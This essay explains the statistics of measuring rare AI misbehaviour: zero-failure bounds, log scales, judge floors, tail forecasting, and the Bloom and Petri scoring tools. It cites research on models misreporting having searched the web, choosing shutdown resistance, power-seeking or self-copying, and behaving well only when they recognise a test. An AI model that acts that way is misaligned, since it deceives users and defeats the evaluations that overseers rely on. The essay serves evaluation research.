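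(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n | Failures in ten million uses at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 295,000 |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
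| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% | 30 |

The second row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used safety test. Kaur (2026) examined eight such test suites in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. None is large enough to show that a rate is below one in a thousand, which takes 2,995 trials without misbehaviour. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same number and adds that evaluators must fix the number of trials in advance, because the formula doesn't hold if they stop when they like the results.

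Tools that stop a test early need care here. When the measured rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's optstop treats its interval as five times wider than it is, so it tests for longer. Its validation runs used a target width of five percentage points. With that target, it could still stop when the interval is one point wide, which is far too wide to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

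The trials also have to be independent, but test authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. By this reckoning, if an expert sends a model a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one trial.

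Even this calculation is impossible for many published zeros. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule. For example, two failures in 500 trials round to 0%. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

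### Why rates need a logarithmic scale

Misbehaviour rates of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by only 0.0999 percentage points, but the first is a thousand times the second. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses, so if two models with these rates are used equally, the first is expected to produce a thousand times as many failures. On a logarithmic scale, like the one METR uses for time horizons, the two rates lie at −3 and −6 (in powers of ten), and each further tenfold reduction in the rate moves a model down by one unit.

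The logarithmic scale for a misbehaviour rate p has no lower end, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches 0. For small rates it is almost the same as the log-odds scale, since ln(p / (1 − p)) is then close to ln p. The lowest positive rate that a test with n trials can record is 1/n, and a model with a much lower true rate will usually score 0, which has no logarithm and so can't be placed on the scale.

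Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent different amounts of harm. Over ten million uses, reducing the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand prevents 9,000 failures, and the next tenfold reduction prevents 900. The logarithm is the right scale for judging how accurate an estimate is, but adding up harm requires the plain rate.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used ratios to check their forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers repeated the count on real use after the release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

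Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. The error is only 0.03 percentage points, but the observed rate was about 21 times the forecast. In ten million conversations, there would be 3,520 cases instead of 170. They think the main cause was that their simulation didn't match the real software closely enough.

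Comparing rates by their ratio doesn't work when one of them is zero, so the observed rate, K failures in N trials, was replaced with (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures, this gives about 0.5% after 100 trials and 0.0005% after 100,000. The second figure is about a thousand times lower only because the test was longer, so readers need to know which rates were originally zero.

### Floors that more trials don't remove

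If the number of trials limits the lowest misbehaviour rate an evaluation can detect, running more trials lowers that limit. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests. When they sampled one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

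More trials don't help when models tie because the grader gives them all its lowest mark. The judge in this study gave marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Suppose one model always refuses firmly and another always hesitates before refusing, but the judge gives both a 0. They would still be tied after a million answers each. Separating them requires either a finer scale at the bottom or situations more likely to produce misbehaviour, just as separating strong systems requires harder tasks.

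Evaluators can also count milder failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, the next adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. A broader definition gives evaluators more failures to count, but a model that often produces gibberish isn't necessarily more likely to cause harm.

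False alarms also set a floor on the failure rates an evaluation can measure. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, models with true failure rates of one in a million and one in a hundred million will both seem to fail about once in 10,000 answers. With 10,000 answers per request, even a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged answer for 63% of requests. In the study by Angell and colleagues, the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers must have been below one in 10,000.

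### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Evaluators can measure misbehaviour too rare to appear in a sample by using probabilities instead of counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a specific answer, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that answer. A query can therefore have an elicitation probability of 0.0001 even if every answer observed so far was safe.

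Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. To forecast how extreme, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest scores, the share S of queries above a given score follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

One query in n lies above the score at which S = 1/n. Solving for that score gives

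Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample and then put in a larger n.

Under the formula, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. In this invented example, an evaluator has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

| Number of queries, n | −ln p | Probability that one query in n exceeds |
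|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 |

The factor here is 0.75. The worst of the first thousand queries brought out the behaviour in about one in a thousand answers, but among a million queries the evaluator should expect about one that brings it out in more than 5% of answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of up to 500,000 and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

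| Forecast | Fitted to the ten highest scores | Fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

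The method also worked on questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

The researchers never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, while people send popular models billions of queries. They also drew the test and later queries from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and a forecast based on ten scores from the old queries can't account for that. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses the same forecasting method but trains models to make their worst risk scores easier to forecast. Such training could make forecasts more reliable without necessarily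 making failures rarer.

### Estimating events that nobody has sampled

This research began at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton observed that the average of a small sample is almost always 0 for rare events, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They studied how often random input would make very small language models produce a particular token. They ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

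One approach was importance sampling, which samples inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the bias this introduces. If an input is 10,000 times as common in the altered sample as in normal use, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. Angell and colleagues later applied the same correction to answers from an altered, less safe version of a model, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

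The other approach needs no examples of the event. Wu and Hilton split the model's internal activity into two parts, treated them as independent and combined the first part from each run with the second part from every run. This turned 65,536 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but it fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. That could happen with a model that misbehaves only in response to a signal its evaluators don't know.

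To score the estimates, they used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of 0. Some methods returned 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets evaluators choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. That choice changed which method scored best. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tended to guess too high could beat a less biased one.

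All of this concerned single tokens from small models, which is a long way from predicting whether an AI agent will sabotage a project.

### A mean score or a share above a cut-off

Evaluators often grade behaviour such as sabotage or flattery instead of counting how often it occurs. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom generates scenarios meant to bring out a chosen behaviour, runs them on the tested model and has a judge model score each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom is now part of Petri 3.0, a broader auditing tool that Anthropic has handed to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

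*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 models by elicitation rate, the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more. Bloom can also report the mean score. In this invented example with 100 transcripts per model, a different model looks worst on each measure.

| Model | Scores | Mean | Share at 7 or more | Share at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 ones, 10 nines | 1.8 | 10% | 10% |
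| B | 50 threes, 50 fives | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| C | 70 twos, 30 sixes | 3.2 | 0% | 30% |

Model A usually behaves perfectly but sometimes does something serious, while Model B always behaves slightly badly. If a 9 stands for destroying a company's data and a 3 for excessive praise, A is clearly more dangerous, although its mean is lower. As with life-satisfaction ratings, recoding the scores can reverse the order of the means. Counting each 9 as 40 would raise A's mean to 4.9, above B's.

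The share of scores above a cut-off can be used even if the steps between marks are unequal, but it records only whether each score is above the cut-off. B and C tie at 0% although C is one mark below the cut-off in 30 transcripts. A slightly stricter judge could move C from the best result to the worst. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human scores on 40 transcripts and found that the judge and the humans agreed most at the top and bottom of the scale. When they repeated scenarios, those with average scores near the middle of the scale also varied the most between runs.

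A share of 0% has the same floor problem. Zero cases out of 100 puts an upper bound of 3% on the true rate, and zero out of 300, the total for each model and behaviour in the Bloom comparison, lowers it to 1%. These bounds apply only to Bloom's scenarios, which are meant to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models by mean scores and warns that the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

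For severe behaviour, I would not let a low mean offset a few high scores, so it is better to publish the number of transcripts that received each score.

### When a model recognises the test

No choice of scale helps if a model behaves differently during tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 also mentioned being evaluated without being asked. It did so in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

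Suppose a model misbehaves once in a thousand uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Only about 100 out of 10,000 tests then show how it behaves in real use, so the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is again about 90.5%. The evaluator would report an upper bound of 0.03%, but the evidence supports a bound of only 3%. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehaviour.

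Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more realistic by rewriting them and filtering out implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, this reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and software. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version of Bloom, the judge also scores each transcript for test awareness and realism, so evaluators can set aside transcripts where the model showed that it recognised the test. But the awareness score has a floor too, since a model that recognises a test without mentioning it can get the same low score as one that doesn't recognise it.

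OpenAI's simulated conversations came much closer to real use, with rates of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Their weakness is that there are too few of them to reliably show very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
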